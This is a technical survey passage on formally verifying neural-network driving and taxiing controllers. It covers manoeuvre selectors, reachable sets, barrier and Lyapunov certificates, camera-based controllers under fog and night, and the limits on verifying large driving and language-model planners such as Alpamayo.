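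Depending on the situation, a sensible driver would stop because the light is about to turn red, yield to the oncoming car, or proceed ahead of it. A single network that outputs an acceleration cannot switch safely between these choices, because its output varies continuously with its input. Suppose the oncoming car crosses between t = 14 and t = 16 seconds. At t = 15, a car that proceeded is beyond 14 m, and a car that yielded is short of 4.5 m. If the starting position shifts gradually from one where the car proceeds to one where it yields, the position at t = 15 also shifts gradually, so some starting position in between puts the car at 9 m, in the oncoming car's path.

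Liu and colleagues prove a version of this argument for networks with common activation functions, including ReLU. Training can make the network switch more steeply, which narrows the range of dangerous starting states. But a steep network turns a small uncertainty about the state into a large uncertainty about the acceleration, so the computed reachable set grows faster and safety is harder to prove. A network that always yields would avoid the problem, but it would also wait when the road is clear.

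They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, trained on trajectories based on normal human driving. The car started about 60 m before the junction, in a range of positions only 10 cm wide. They simulated up to a million starts in this range and found some that put the car in the conflict area at the same time as the oncoming car.

Engineers can also train a network to have small reachable sets. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) penalize large reachable sets when training networks that control quadrotors and push objects. This should make proofs easier, but it doesn't help a continuous network choose whether to go before or after the oncoming car.

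### One network for each manoeuvre

Liu and colleagues propose a design in which a selector network reads the state and picks stop, yield or proceed. The network for that manoeuvre then chooses the accelerations until the selector runs again. All four networks have two hidden layers of ten neurons. The selector's choice can jump from one manoeuvre to another, so the continuity argument does not apply. The aircraft and robot policies that pick the best-scoring action share this advantage.

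To verify the planner, a tool computes the reachable set a few steps at a time:

1. Divide the current set of states into small cells.
2. For each cell, bound the selector's output and list every manoeuvre it might pick.
3. For each manoeuvre on the list, bound the accelerations that its network might choose, and compute where the car could go. If the calculation runs out of time or memory, or becomes too inaccurate, divide the cell further and try again.
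4. Combine the results and repeat until the car reaches its goal.

The planner is safe if the combined set never includes a position between 4.5 m and 14 m while the oncoming car might be crossing. If it includes one, the verdict is "uncertain", because the overlap may come from overestimation. Liu and colleagues used ReachNN and POLAR, which replace each network with a polynomial whose error is bounded. A Reluplex-type solver could answer the question in step 2, since it concerns a single decision by a network with five inputs and 20 hidden neurons.

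The tool proved the left turn safe when the oncoming car's crossing time was fixed at 14 to 16 seconds. It also proved the turn safe when the predicted crossing time started as 13 to 21 seconds and narrowed to 20 to 21 seconds as the cars approached. In the second case the selector ran several times, so the reachable set was much larger because it had to include cars that changed manoeuvre on the way. Running the selector more often lets the car react sooner but makes verification harder.

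In the second scenario, a car merges onto a highway from a 150 m side road. It travels at 25 m/s, with a truck about 24 m behind at roughly the same speed. The car needs a stretch of road where it is always more than 19.75 m from the truck. With a single network, the approximation error grew until the analysis had to stop early. With a selector and separate networks for yielding and proceeding, the tool proved that the car can merge anywhere between 80 m and 110 m.

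These proofs cover very few starting states. In the first left-turn proof, the starting positions span 30 cm and the speeds span 0.01 m/s. Covering starts from 50 to 100 m away at speeds of 8 to 12 m/s would take about 67,000 sets of that size, even for a single crossing time and a single moment in the traffic-light cycle. The single network's left-turn test also began about 4 m closer to the junction, so the comparison is inexact.

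The starting states are also easy, because a car that held its speed would pass both tests. It would leave the conflict area at about t = 13.5 in the left turn and stay at least 21 m ahead of the truck in the merge. The results show that a tool can handle a planner with several manoeuvres, but these starts did not require more than one.

### When the selector chooses badly

In the left turn with a fixed crossing time, the tool could not rule out any of the three manoeuvres, and all three were safe. The proof would therefore hold even if the selector picked at random, so it is not evidence that the selector chooses well.

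The choice between stopping and proceeding matters more as the car nears the junction. Suppose the car travels at 10.5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs about 18 m to stop. It can stop short of the conflict area if it is at least 14 m before the junction. If the oncoming car is five seconds away, proceeding is safe from anywhere within 38 m of the junction. Between 14 m and 38 m, both choices are safe, and the selector can switch anywhere in that range. If the oncoming car is two seconds away, proceeding is safe only within 7 m. Between 7 m and 14 m, neither choice is safe, and the proof has to show that earlier decisions keep the car out of that stretch.

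Near the point where the selector switches, the tool usually has to allow for both manoeuvres because its bounds on the selector's output are not exact. A designer therefore needs to place the switch well inside a region where both manoeuvres are safe. If no such region exists, verification may fail even if the selector always chooses correctly.

### What the proofs assume about other traffic

Each scenario has only one other vehicle. In the left turn, Liu and colleagues assume that the oncoming car crosses within the predicted window and that new predictions only narrow that window. The turning car follows a fixed path and has exact measurements of its own position and speed. In the merge, they assume that the truck keeps a constant speed because it is heavy.

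The prediction is the weakest of these assumptions. In the first left-turn proof, a car moving at a steady 10.5 m/s would occupy the conflict area from about t = 12.5 to t = 13.5. If the oncoming driver sped up and arrived at t = 13 instead of t = 14, the cars could collide without contradicting the proof. A wider window would cover more drivers, but the car would have to yield more often.

### A long guarantee from one-step checks

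Reachable sets tend to become less precise with every step, as they did for aircraft. A certificate avoids this because nobody has to follow the system for more than one step. It is a function h of the state, often a small network. If f is the planner and g(s, a) is the state that follows when it takes action a in state s, the certificate has to meet three conditions:

1. h(s) ≤ 0 for every permitted starting state s.
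2. h(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
3. If h(s) ≤ 0, then h(g(s, f(s))) ≤ 0.

Together they guarantee safety for unlimited time, by the same reasoning as for the safeable advisories in aircraft: h starts at or below zero, and condition 3 keeps it there at every step. Control engineers call such a function a barrier function. (Many papers use the opposite sign, with positive values for safe states.)

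Each condition becomes a verification query. For condition 3, the verifier searches for a state where h(s) ≤ 0 but h(g(s, f(s))) > 0. This query contains one copy of the planner, two copies of the certificate and one step of the vehicle's motion, however long the journey is.

h cannot be negative in every collision-free state. A car 10 m from a wall and travelling towards it at 30 m/s has not crashed, but no planner can prevent the crash, so h must be positive there.

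Braking for a stationary obstacle gives a simple example. A car travels at up to 30 m/s, and every half second the planner either holds the speed or brakes at 6 m/s². Let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres and v the speed in metres per second. The following certificate uses nine ReLUs:

h(d, v) = 0.25v + 0.5 × [ReLU(v − 3) + ReLU(v − 6) + … + ReLU(v − 27)] − d

The terms before "− d" closely follow the stopping distance, v²/12, and equal it exactly at multiples of 3 m/s. At 30 m/s they add up to 75 m. Condition 1 holds if the car starts with at least this much room, and condition 2 holds because h is positive whenever d is negative.

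For condition 3, holding the speed for half a second brings the car v/2 closer and so raises h by v/2. Braking lowers the speed by 3 m/s, which reduces the stopping distance by exactly as much as the car travels, so h stays the same. (Below 3 m/s the car stops within the half second, and h does not rise.) The planner therefore meets condition 3 if it brakes whenever h is between −v/2 and 0. At 30 m/s:

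- At 100 m, h is −25. The car can hold its speed, which takes it to 85 m and raises h to −10.
- At 85 m, holding the speed again would take the car to 70 m and raise h to 5, so it has to brake.
- After half a second of braking, the car is at 70.75 m and travelling at 27 m/s. The stopping distance is 60.75 m, so h is still −10. It stays at −10 until the car stops, 10 m from the obstacle.

A planner that brakes only within 40 m of the obstacle, as in the earlier example, would fail. The verifier could return d = 80 and v = 30 as a counterexample, where h is −5 but rises to 10 after another half second at full speed. Apart from the ReLUs, this query is nonlinear only in the last half second before the car stops, so a Reluplex-type solver could handle it with little change.

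The shape of the certificate affects how the car drives. The linear function h = 5v − d also meets the conditions and needs no ReLUs, but at 30 m/s it would make the car brake 165 m from the obstacle, compared with 90 m for the version with nine ReLUs. A larger certificate can allow more efficient driving, but it is usually harder to verify.

A car that never moves also meets the barrier conditions. To prove progress, engineers use a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The planner has to reduce it at every step, for instance so that

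V(g(s, f(s))) ≤ 0.9 × V(s).

After 22 steps, V is then below a tenth of its starting value. This too is a query about one step.

### How large a certificate tools can check

The certificate networks in current benchmarks are small. In VNN-COMP 2026, Ladner and colleagues included 12 networks from a benchmark of certificates for control systems, with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. Another benchmark had 80 queries about the stability of a single network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, left at most one of the 92 queries unsolved, although the time limits averaged about 90 seconds on the first benchmark and under 30 on the second.

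The competition's cruise-control benchmark, which α,β-CROWN solved completely, consists of 50 queries about one network.

Specialised tools can check larger certificates. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, verified barrier functions with up to 512 neurons in three hidden layers. Unlike condition 3, their condition requires only that some permitted action keeps the system safe, whether or not a given planner would choose it. A separate program can then override the planner when the planner chooses a different action, so the planner can be any size. In the braking example, h passes this test because braking always keeps it at or below zero.

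The other difference is that time is continuous, so the condition limits how fast h may rise:

dh/dt ≤ −h.

If h is −10, it may rise by at most 10 per second, and at zero it may not rise at all. Checking this requires bounds on the network's slope as well as its output. Vertovec and colleagues extended bound propagation to compute both. Their tool divides the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, and splits any region where the bounds are inconclusive.

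On an ordinary desktop, the tool verified one certificate with two layers of 64 neurons in 1.7 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took over ten minutes. The tool verified the 512-neuron certificate in under two and a half minutes, while dReal timed out. But another certificate with two layers of 64 neurons took the tool 36 minutes and three million regions, so the system that a certificate describes can affect verification time more than the certificate's size does.

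### Reusing a small proof for a long platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow each other automatically. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, trained planners and certificates for a platoon with three followers. Each follower controls its acceleration, within 5 m/s² either way, based on the gaps and speeds in the platoon. Each vehicle has its own barrier function and Lyapunov function, because a single certificate for the whole platoon would need more inputs with every added vehicle.

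The Lyapunov condition for vehicle i allows for the effect of its neighbours:

(V_i after the step − V_i before) / T ≤ λ_i1 V_1 + λ_i2 V_2 + … − e

T is the step length, and the weights λ describe how strongly each vehicle affects vehicle i. Weights between different vehicles must be nonnegative, and every eigenvalue of the weight matrix must have a negative real part, which ensures that disturbances die away. The barrier condition has the same form with the inequality reversed, because Zhou and colleagues use positive values for safe states. The margin e covers the errors from treating time as discrete steps and from using a learned model of the vehicles' motion.

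Marabou checked the conditions one vehicle at a time. Whenever it found a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues added 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data and retrained the networks. Training and verification took about 37 minutes for three followers and two hours for six, but did not finish within the time limit for 30 or 300.

They therefore reused the planners and certificates from the three-vehicle platoon for platoons of 30 and 300, with no further training or verification. The theorem they cite to justify this pairs each vehicle in the new platoon with a different vehicle in the verified one. Three vehicles are too few for such a pairing, so the theorem as stated does not cover the larger platoons.

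Reuse may still be sound if all followers have the same planner and the same kind of neighbours, but someone has to check the weights for the full platoon. For example, if each vehicle's weight is −1 on itself and 0.6 on the vehicles directly ahead and behind, the eigenvalue condition holds for up to four vehicles and fails for five or more. If each vehicle depends only on those ahead of it and its weight on itself is negative, the condition holds for a platoon of any length.

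The certificates also raised the followers' average error in matching the desired speed by 12% compared with the original planner, while the average time to collision rose slightly, from 27.4 to 27.9. Certificates that ignored the neighbours did worse on both measures, with a 13% larger speed error and an average time to collision of 24.0.

The learned vehicle model is a further weakness. Zhou and colleagues measured its error on a grid of sample states and used the largest value in the margin e. The proof holds for the real vehicle only if the error is no larger between the grid points. They could compare the model with exact equations because their vehicles were simulated, but a real lorry's braking varies with its load and the weather.

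In the braking example, a modest modeling error can cause a crash. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 6, a car traveling at 30 m/s that starts braking 85 m from the obstacle, as the certificate permits, hits it at about 7 m/s. A certificate designed for the weaker brakes would prevent this, but it would make every car at that speed start braking at 105 m instead of 90 m.

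## Steering directly from camera images

A network that steers from a camera receives the brightness of every pixel, rather than the distances and speeds that the planners in the last section receive. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of a requirement about all images that show a car 5 metres ahead. The car may have any colour or shape, the weather may vary, and other objects may stand beside the road. Nobody has a formula over pixel values that picks out exactly these images. Images of a pedestrian are even harder to define this way, because a pedestrian can wear anything and stand in any pose.

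### Boxes of pixels

The usual substitute is to check that the output stays the same when every pixel of a single image may vary by up to some radius. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, by Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, reports this check for a Boeing network with about 100,000 neurons that classifies obstacles in colour images of 255 × 255 pixels. With a limit of two hours per image, the verifier proved the property for all 20 test images at a radius of 0.0001. At 0.001 it proved it for six, found counterexamples for two and ran out of time on twelve, and at 0.01 it proved it for none. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so the two smaller radii cover no other image that an 8-bit camera could record.

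Verifiers have improved since then. Ladner and colleagues report proofs for about 35% of the test images on the networks trained to resist pixel changes of 8/255 (about 0.03), though the images have only 32 × 32 pixels.

Nightfall changes pixels far more than that. Suppose the road's brightness drops from 0.4 by day to 0.1 at night, and the lane marking's from 0.8 to 0.3. A box around the day image needs a radius of 0.5 to include the night image. Because each pixel can vary independently, the same box also includes images in which the marking has vanished, is darker than the road, or veers towards the kerb. No network can steer correctly on all of these, so the verifier will find a counterexample that has nothing to do with night driving.

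### One number for the weather

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, replaced the box with a line between two images. They used CARLA, an open driving simulator, which can render the view from exactly the same point in clear weather and in fog. The input set consists of all blends of the two images:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

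The parameter s sets the strength of the fog, from a clear image at s = 0 to full fog at s = 1. The verifier therefore has one unknown number instead of the 7,056 colour values in the smallest networks' images. Ghalan and colleagues built the same kind of set for night and low sun.

The networks control only the steering, which they update five times a second, while a separate controller holds the car at 8.94 m/s (20 mph). One route is a highway loop and the other an arterial road with tighter bends. For each road, Ghalan and colleagues trained a large network of about 107,000 ReLUs to copy a conventional path-following program. They then trained two smaller networks to copy the large one, the first using only clear weather and the second using all four conditions. On the highway, the clear-trained network has 5,152 ReLUs and the mixed-trained network has 15,456. On the arterial road, they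 have 50,944 and 101,888, so the mixed-trained network is almost as large as the one it copies.

The verifier used bound propagation at points 1.6 seconds apart along the route, with 133 points on the arterial. At each point it divided the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded the steering on each. A whole lap took a few minutes on one graphics processor. Verifying networks this large is feasible because only one input varies.

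### How much steering error a lane can absorb

To turn a steering change into a verdict, Ghalan and colleagues calculated how large an error would push the car out of its lane:

1. The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves (3.5 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 m on each side.
2. A constant steering error Δ, in radians, turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of about vΔ/L. After t seconds its heading is wrong by vΔt/L.
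3. The car then drifts sideways at v times that heading error. Adding up the drift over T seconds gives an offset of v²T²Δ/(2L).
4. With L = 3.005 m, v = 8.94 m/s and T = 1.85 s, the offset reaches 0.668 m when Δ is about 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.
5. The network expresses steering as a fraction of the 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.84/70 = 0.0120.

The horizon T represents how long an error lasts before the car corrects it or leaves the lane. A brief error does little harm, so Ghalan and colleagues applied the tolerance to an average over the lap rather than to single images. At each point they took the difference between the steering on the blended image and on the clear one, then averaged these differences. They certified a network for a condition if the average stayed within ±0.0120 for every choice of strengths, even if the strengths varied from point to point.

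They also drove each network for three laps in each condition at full strength:

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear-trained | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed-trained | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| Arterial, clear-trained | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
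| Arterial, mixed-trained | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

Ten of the twelve verdicts match the driving, with six of six matching on the highway and four of six on the arterial. The highway matches are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose T to fit the highway laps, so only the arterial is an independent test.

In the two mismatches, the mixed-trained network drove cleanly in fog and at night but failed certification. The average exceeds the tolerance only when the strength changes from point to point, reaching 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. In the simulator, the weather is even, so this never happens. Ghalan and colleagues found actual strengths that produce these averages, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. Real fog comes in patches, so it is reasonable to test with varying strength,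 but not with fog that comes and goes completely every 14 m.

The clear-trained arterial network had its largest average errors at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun. The average reached 1.01 times the tolerance at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 times at a low-sun strength of 0.60. At full strength it was 0.69 times the tolerance in fog and 0.37 times in low sun, so the network would have passed a check that used only full-strength images.

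### Failures that the lap average missed

The failed laps were at full strength, where the average was within tolerance in both conditions, so the criterion missed those failures. Ghalan and colleagues attribute them to the intermediate strengths, but an error at strength 0.41 cannot push a car out of its lane at strength 1. The verdicts match the driving results only because the same networks broke the tolerance at other strengths, which nobody has yet tested by driving. The clear-trained highway network in low sun may be a third such case, since it does not appear to break the tolerance at any single strength either.

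Averaging over the lap is a likely cause. Suppose fog makes the network steer wrongly by ten times the tolerance at five consecutive points on one bend and has no effect elsewhere. The average over the lap's 133 points is 50/133, or 0.38, of the tolerance, so the network passes. On the road, that error would last more than six seconds and use up the lane margin in about 0.6 seconds. Averaging also lets errors to the left on one bend cancel errors to the right on another.

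Ghalan and colleagues tried using the single worst image instead, but this rejected networks that drove cleanly. An average over the 1.85-second horizon would fit the derivation better, but it would need images at every steering decision, 0.2 seconds apart, because the horizon contains only one or two images at the current spacing. This would take about eight times as much computation, which is still modest.

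The tolerance also depends on the car starting from the centre of the lane and on the weather being the only source of error. Even in clear weather, the arterial network trained on clear-weather images let the car stray up to 0.42 m from the centre, leaving 0.25 m of the 0.668 m margin. Once the car drifts, its camera also views the road from positions that the verified images do not cover.

Ghalan and colleagues report that every highway verdict holds over a range of horizons that spans a factor of 1.7 and includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver. They make no such claim for the arterial. The tolerance is proportional to 1/T², where T is the horizon, so a horizon of 1.5 seconds would raise the arterial's tolerance to 0.0183. The mixed-trained network's worst averages in fog and at night would then be about 0.78 and 0.80 of the tolerance, and it would probably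 pass both. The fog failure at strength 0.41 is so slight that shortening the horizon to 1.83 seconds would remove it.

A blend also imitates thin fog poorly, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Suppose dense fog preserves 50% of a lane marking's contrast at 20 m and 3% at 100 m. An equal blend of the foggy and clear images preserves 75% at 20 m and 52% at 100 m. Real fog that preserves 75% at 20 m would preserve only 24% at 100 m, so the blend shows the distant road much too clearly. Blends of day and night also contain half-lit headlights. The simulator can render thinner fog directly, so the network's steering on those images could be compared with its steering on the blends to measure the effect of this inaccuracy.

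The way fog is simulated could matter a lot. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted to it far more strongly than to the rendered fog. They also considered real photographs of the same places in good and bad weather, but the pairs came from separate drives, so the viewpoint changed along with the weather. All their evidence therefore comes from a simulator. The arterial result may also be hard to reproduce, since they trained 16 more mixed-condition networks for that road and none passed a driving test with a stricter limit.

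### A network that draws the runway

A line between two images can represent only one kind of change at one place. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) covers a range of positions by training a second network to produce the images. The controller keeps a light aircraft on the runway while it taxis at 5 m/s. It reads a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed formula then gives the steering angle, −0.74p − 0.44θ.

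The image generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images, against a second network that learned to distinguish generated images from simulator images. Its inputs are p, θ and two numbers that represent everything else that affects the view, such as where the next dash of the centreline appears. Its output feeds straight into the controller, so the combined network has the same four inputs, and engineers state the safety requirement in terms of two of them, p and θ.

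Katz, Corso and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell they bounded the steering over all values of the two extra numbers, then worked out which cells the aircraft could enter next. They proved that an aircraft that starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it. If the heading error starts below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and remains there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably have no time to turn.

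These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. One version of the generator drew only the stretches between centreline dashes. A proof based on it would have left out every view with a dash, and no one could have detected the omission from the verifier's answer. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce to each training image, and measured the distance between the two. Turning one pixel from white to black counts as a distance of 1. The version they chose could match the training images much more closely than the faulty one.

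This check is useful, but all the training images came from one 200 m stretch of runway, so it cannot detect whether the generator misses skid marks or wet tarmac elsewhere. Even the chosen generator rarely reproduces a real image exactly, so strictly speaking the proof omits most of the generator's training images. Allowing a small pixel change around each generated image would cover some of them, and Katz, Corso and colleagues propose this as future work.

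Cai and colleagues obtained tighter results on the same task. They analysed the aircraft's motion together with the networks and followed two steering decisions in one calculation, which rounds the result to whole cells half as often. The region where the aircraft settles shrank from 661 cells to 240.

They also applied the method to emergency braking behind a stopped car, with larger networks and a generator that takes the distance and four extra numbers. At 20 decisions a second, rounding to whole cells greatly overstated the car's movement. A car 60 m away and moving at under 0.3 m/s travels at most 1.5 cm between decisions, but the computed set can advance by a whole 0.6 m cell each time, reaching the obstacle within five seconds. The tool proved none of the 10,000 cells safe when each calculation covered one decision, and 2,669 when it covered three. Simulations found crashes from 3,463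 others, leaving 3,868 undecided. Reducing the rate to 10 decisions a second cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, although the car braked slightly less well.

The 2026 verification competition used networks from both tasks. One benchmark tests whether the output of the joined taxiing network, which has about 203,000 parameters, stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula in each small region. Of its 60 queries, 59 have proofs and one has a counterexample, and nine tools solved all 60. None of the queries checks whether the aircraft stays on the runway, although a proved linear formula can help calculate that.

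The other benchmark connects generators of road images to networks that estimate the distance to the car ahead. Tools must check whether the estimate matches the distance given to the generator. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The best two tools solved 20 of the 21 queries, and in 12 of those they found images for which the estimate was too far off.

### World models without random inputs

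The extra numbers in a generator have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot derive limits for them from the real scene. If the limits are wide, the generator may produce images that the camera never would, and the reachable set grows. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes these numbers. Its world model, a network that predicts what the camera will see, produces exactly one 96 × 96 pixel image for each physical state.

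The image generator was trained to be most accurate at the pixels that affect steering or braking. These were found by covering small patches of an image and measuring how much the controller's action changed. Training also penalised any difference between the controller's action on the generated image and on the real one. On a simulated braking task and three standard control problems, the computed range of the safety margin was between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a generator that has extra inputs. The controller's actions were also closer to those it took on the original images.

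Geng and colleagues also split each inconclusive region of starting states along the variable that most changes the controller's later actions, unless the region seemed to contain both safe and unsafe states. For a cart that balances a pole, this left 8.2% of starting states undecided, compared with 21.9% when they halved every variable. In the braking task, 55.6% remained undecided after 800 seconds. Most of the overestimate came from the image and control networks, not from the equations of motion.

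A model that draws one image per state also leaves out all other variation, so the proof doesn't cover the different images the camera would record if the lighting changed or the car ahead had a different colour. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates apply only to the loop containing the world model, and that the world model may fail under large changes in lighting or with cluttered backgrounds. Even without such changes, the simulated car's path in the braking task differed from the path with original camera images by an average of about 4.5% of each state variable's range. Geng and colleagues leave bounding that difference to future work. The world model's training depends on the controller's reactions, so a developer who retrains the controller may also have to retrain the world model before repeating the verification.

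## Large driving models and language models as planners

Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA, takes video from several cameras, writes a short explanation of what the car should do, and then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Language models can also plan for robots by writing out the steps in words. Current verifiers cannot verify either kind of planner as a whole, and faster solvers would remove only some of the obstacles.

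### How Alpamayo produces a plan

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) describes the largest model, released in August 2026. Its backbone of 32 billion parameters processes images and text, and an "action expert" of 2.3 billion parameters produces the path. The model takes in four recent frames from each of six cameras, a text prompt and the car's recent motion. NVIDIA offers it to developers for use in the cloud. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes a smaller version, with a backbone of 8.2 billion parameters and an action expert that also has 2.3 billion. The original model, which NVIDIA now calls *Alpamayo 1*, has driven a real car in a city, taking 99 milliseconds per plan.

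*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper on that first model, explains how it makes a plan:

1. The backbone converts each image into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small part of the image. An image of 448 × 280 pixels gives 160 tokens.
2. The backbone writes its explanation one token at a time. Each new token becomes an input for the next.
3. The action expert draws 128 random numbers and turns them, in ten small steps, into 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, one pair for each tenth of a second.
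4. Equations of motion convert these pairs into positions. For example, the speed after each tenth of a second is the previous speed plus 0.1 times the acceleration.

If a_t is the list of 128 numbers at stage t, which runs from 0 to 1, each of the ten steps computes

a_{t+0.1} = a_t + 0.1 × v(a_t, scene, explanation),

where v is the output of the action expert. Suppose the right value for one of the numbers is −3 and the random draw is 1. A well-trained expert returns −4, the difference between the two, so the first step moves the number to 0.6 and the tenth reaches −3. If some drivers in the training data braked in such a scene and others kept going, the random draw can decide which of them the plan follows.

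### Planning in words

Some planners have no action expert. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions Drive-GPT and AgentDriver, two early driving systems that plan by writing text or calling software tools. A household robot could work the same way. Given the instruction "clear the table" and a description of the room, a language model might write "pick up the cup, go to the kitchen, put the cup in the sink". Other software then matches each phrase to an action the robot can perform.

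The next table applies the five conditions for Reluplex-type verification to both designs.

| Condition | Alpamayo 2 Super | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, supported operations | Fixed weights, but with attention, repeated steps and random draws | The same, and an outside supplier may update the model |
| Few inputs | Millions of pixel values | Any text that fits in the prompt |
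| Requirement written as constraints | Possible for the path, but not for the scene | Neither the instruction nor the plan is in physical quantities |
| Query solvable in time | About 250 times as many parameters as the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 | Similar difficulties if the model has billions of parameters |
| One decision, or a usable model of the surroundings | Needs a model of other road users | Possible if the robot has a few well-defined actions |

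The language-model planner can do better on the last condition. For example, a warehouse robot that only moves pallets between numbered bays may have a written model of its task, like those used in classical planning, even if a language model produces its plans.

### The transformers that verifiers can handle

Alpamayo and modern language models are transformers, networks that repeatedly update each token using information from the others. The vision-transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 shows the current state of verification for this design. It contains two networks, with two and three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, that sort images of 32 × 32 pixels into ten classes. Ladner and colleagues report that the benchmark's designers deliberately kept the networks shallow and narrow, and replaced one operation with a simpler one. For each query, the verifier must determine whether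 the class stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of the brightness range.

α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, with a limit of 100 seconds each. Vibecheck proved 111 and PyRAT 70. The designers had removed images that a basic method could verify, so the tools would probably solve a larger share of ordinary images. However, the networks classify only about 60% of images correctly even without any change to the pixels.

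Alpamayo 2 Super has about 450,000 times as many parameters as the larger of these networks, and its action expert has about 30,000 times as many. Tools in the same competition solved nearly all the queries about the much larger road-image networks, some of which are also vision transformers, so size alone does not rule out verification. But those networks have only five inputs, each restricted to a small range, whereas Alpamayo's 24 images contain about nine million colour values at the resolution in the example above.

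The number of tokens also matters, because a transformer compares them in pairs. The three-layer competition network divides its image into 16 patches, which makes 256 pairs. At 160 tokens per image, 24 images make 3,840 tokens and up to 14.7 million pairs, and every layer repeats the comparison. According to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), the part of Alpamayo 1 that writes the explanation has 36 such layers.

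Even loading the model would be a problem on the competition's hardware. NVIDIA measured a peak of about 76 GB of GPU memory when Alpamayo 2 Super produced one path from seven cameras. The competition's GPUs have at most 24 GB, and a verifier must store bounds as well as the network.

### Attention and normalisation

Fixing the state of every ReLU makes a ReLU network linear. Nothing similar works for attention, the operation that combines tokens. Attention replaces a token's value with a weighted average of the tokens' values, where token j has the weight

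w_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + …).

The score s_j is a product of numbers from both tokens, and these numbers all depend on the input. The verifier must therefore handle products, exponentials and a division, none of which are piecewise linear.

α,β-CROWN encloses such curves between straight lines and splits their ranges when the result is too loose. For the curve x² over a range of width w, the line joining the two ends is up to w²/4 too high. That is an error of 1 for x between −1 and 1, and 0.25 after the range is split in half. More splits make the error as small as necessary, but it never reaches zero, so a requirement that holds only narrowly can take a very large number of them.

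Normalisation causes a different problem. Transformers usually rescale each token by subtracting the average of its values and dividing by their spread. For a token with just two values, this turns (2.00, 2.01) into roughly (−1, 1) and (2.01, 2.00) into roughly (1, −1), so changing each value by 0.01 reverses the result. If the verifier cannot rule out a spread close to zero, its bounds after the division may be too wide to use. The vision-transformer benchmark avoids this by using batch normalisation, which is linear because it divides by a constant fixed during training.

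Better bounds and faster hardware should make both operations easier to verify, and developers can choose simpler operations. Rounding needs separate treatment because a proof over real numbers is less reliable for a model that uses a coarse 16-bit format than for one that uses 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's measurements used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128, so it rounds 100.2 to 100.

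### Repeated steps and random draws

The explanation is hard to verify because each token affects all the later ones. If the bounds for a small range of inputs leave two possible tokens at each of 40 positions, there are 2⁴⁰ possible explanations, about a trillion, and each may lead to a different path. Even if most mean the same thing, the verifier would have to prove that they all lead to safe paths. An engineer could instead require a safe path for any explanation at all, but the query would then include false ones, such as "the road is clear" when a lorry has stopped ahead.

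The action expert runs ten times per plan, so a query about the path needs ten linked copies of the expert. During training, Alpamayo also learns to write the path as 128 tokens, one after another, but it uses the ten-step method when driving because that is much faster. The ten-step method also leaves fewer steps to verify.

A verifier can treat the 128 random numbers as extra inputs, because the rest of the action expert's calculation is fixed once they are known. The numbers come from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so a query over a finite range leaves out some draws. About one draw in 14,000 has at least one number outside the range −5 to 5, and about one in four million has one outside −6 to 6. A proof over either range would cover all but that fraction of draws, although such wide ranges would make the query very hard.

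A developer can also remove the randomness by always using the same 128 numbers and always choosing the highest-scoring token. Amir and colleagues similarly made their robot policies always take the most likely action. The proof then covers only the version without randomness, so the car has to use that version, even if it drives less well.

### No formula for a safe plan

Hu and colleagues write that the opacity of learned planners makes formal verification extremely challenging. Opacity matters mainly because no value inside Alpamayo is guaranteed to equal a physical quantity that a requirement could use. A solver needs the network's weights and a requirement, but not an explanation of how the network works.

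The path itself is easy to describe because it consists of positions in metres. "The planned speed never exceeds 30 m/s" is a simple constraint on the output. "The path never comes within a metre of a pedestrian" also depends on where the pedestrians are, which the model receives only as pixels.

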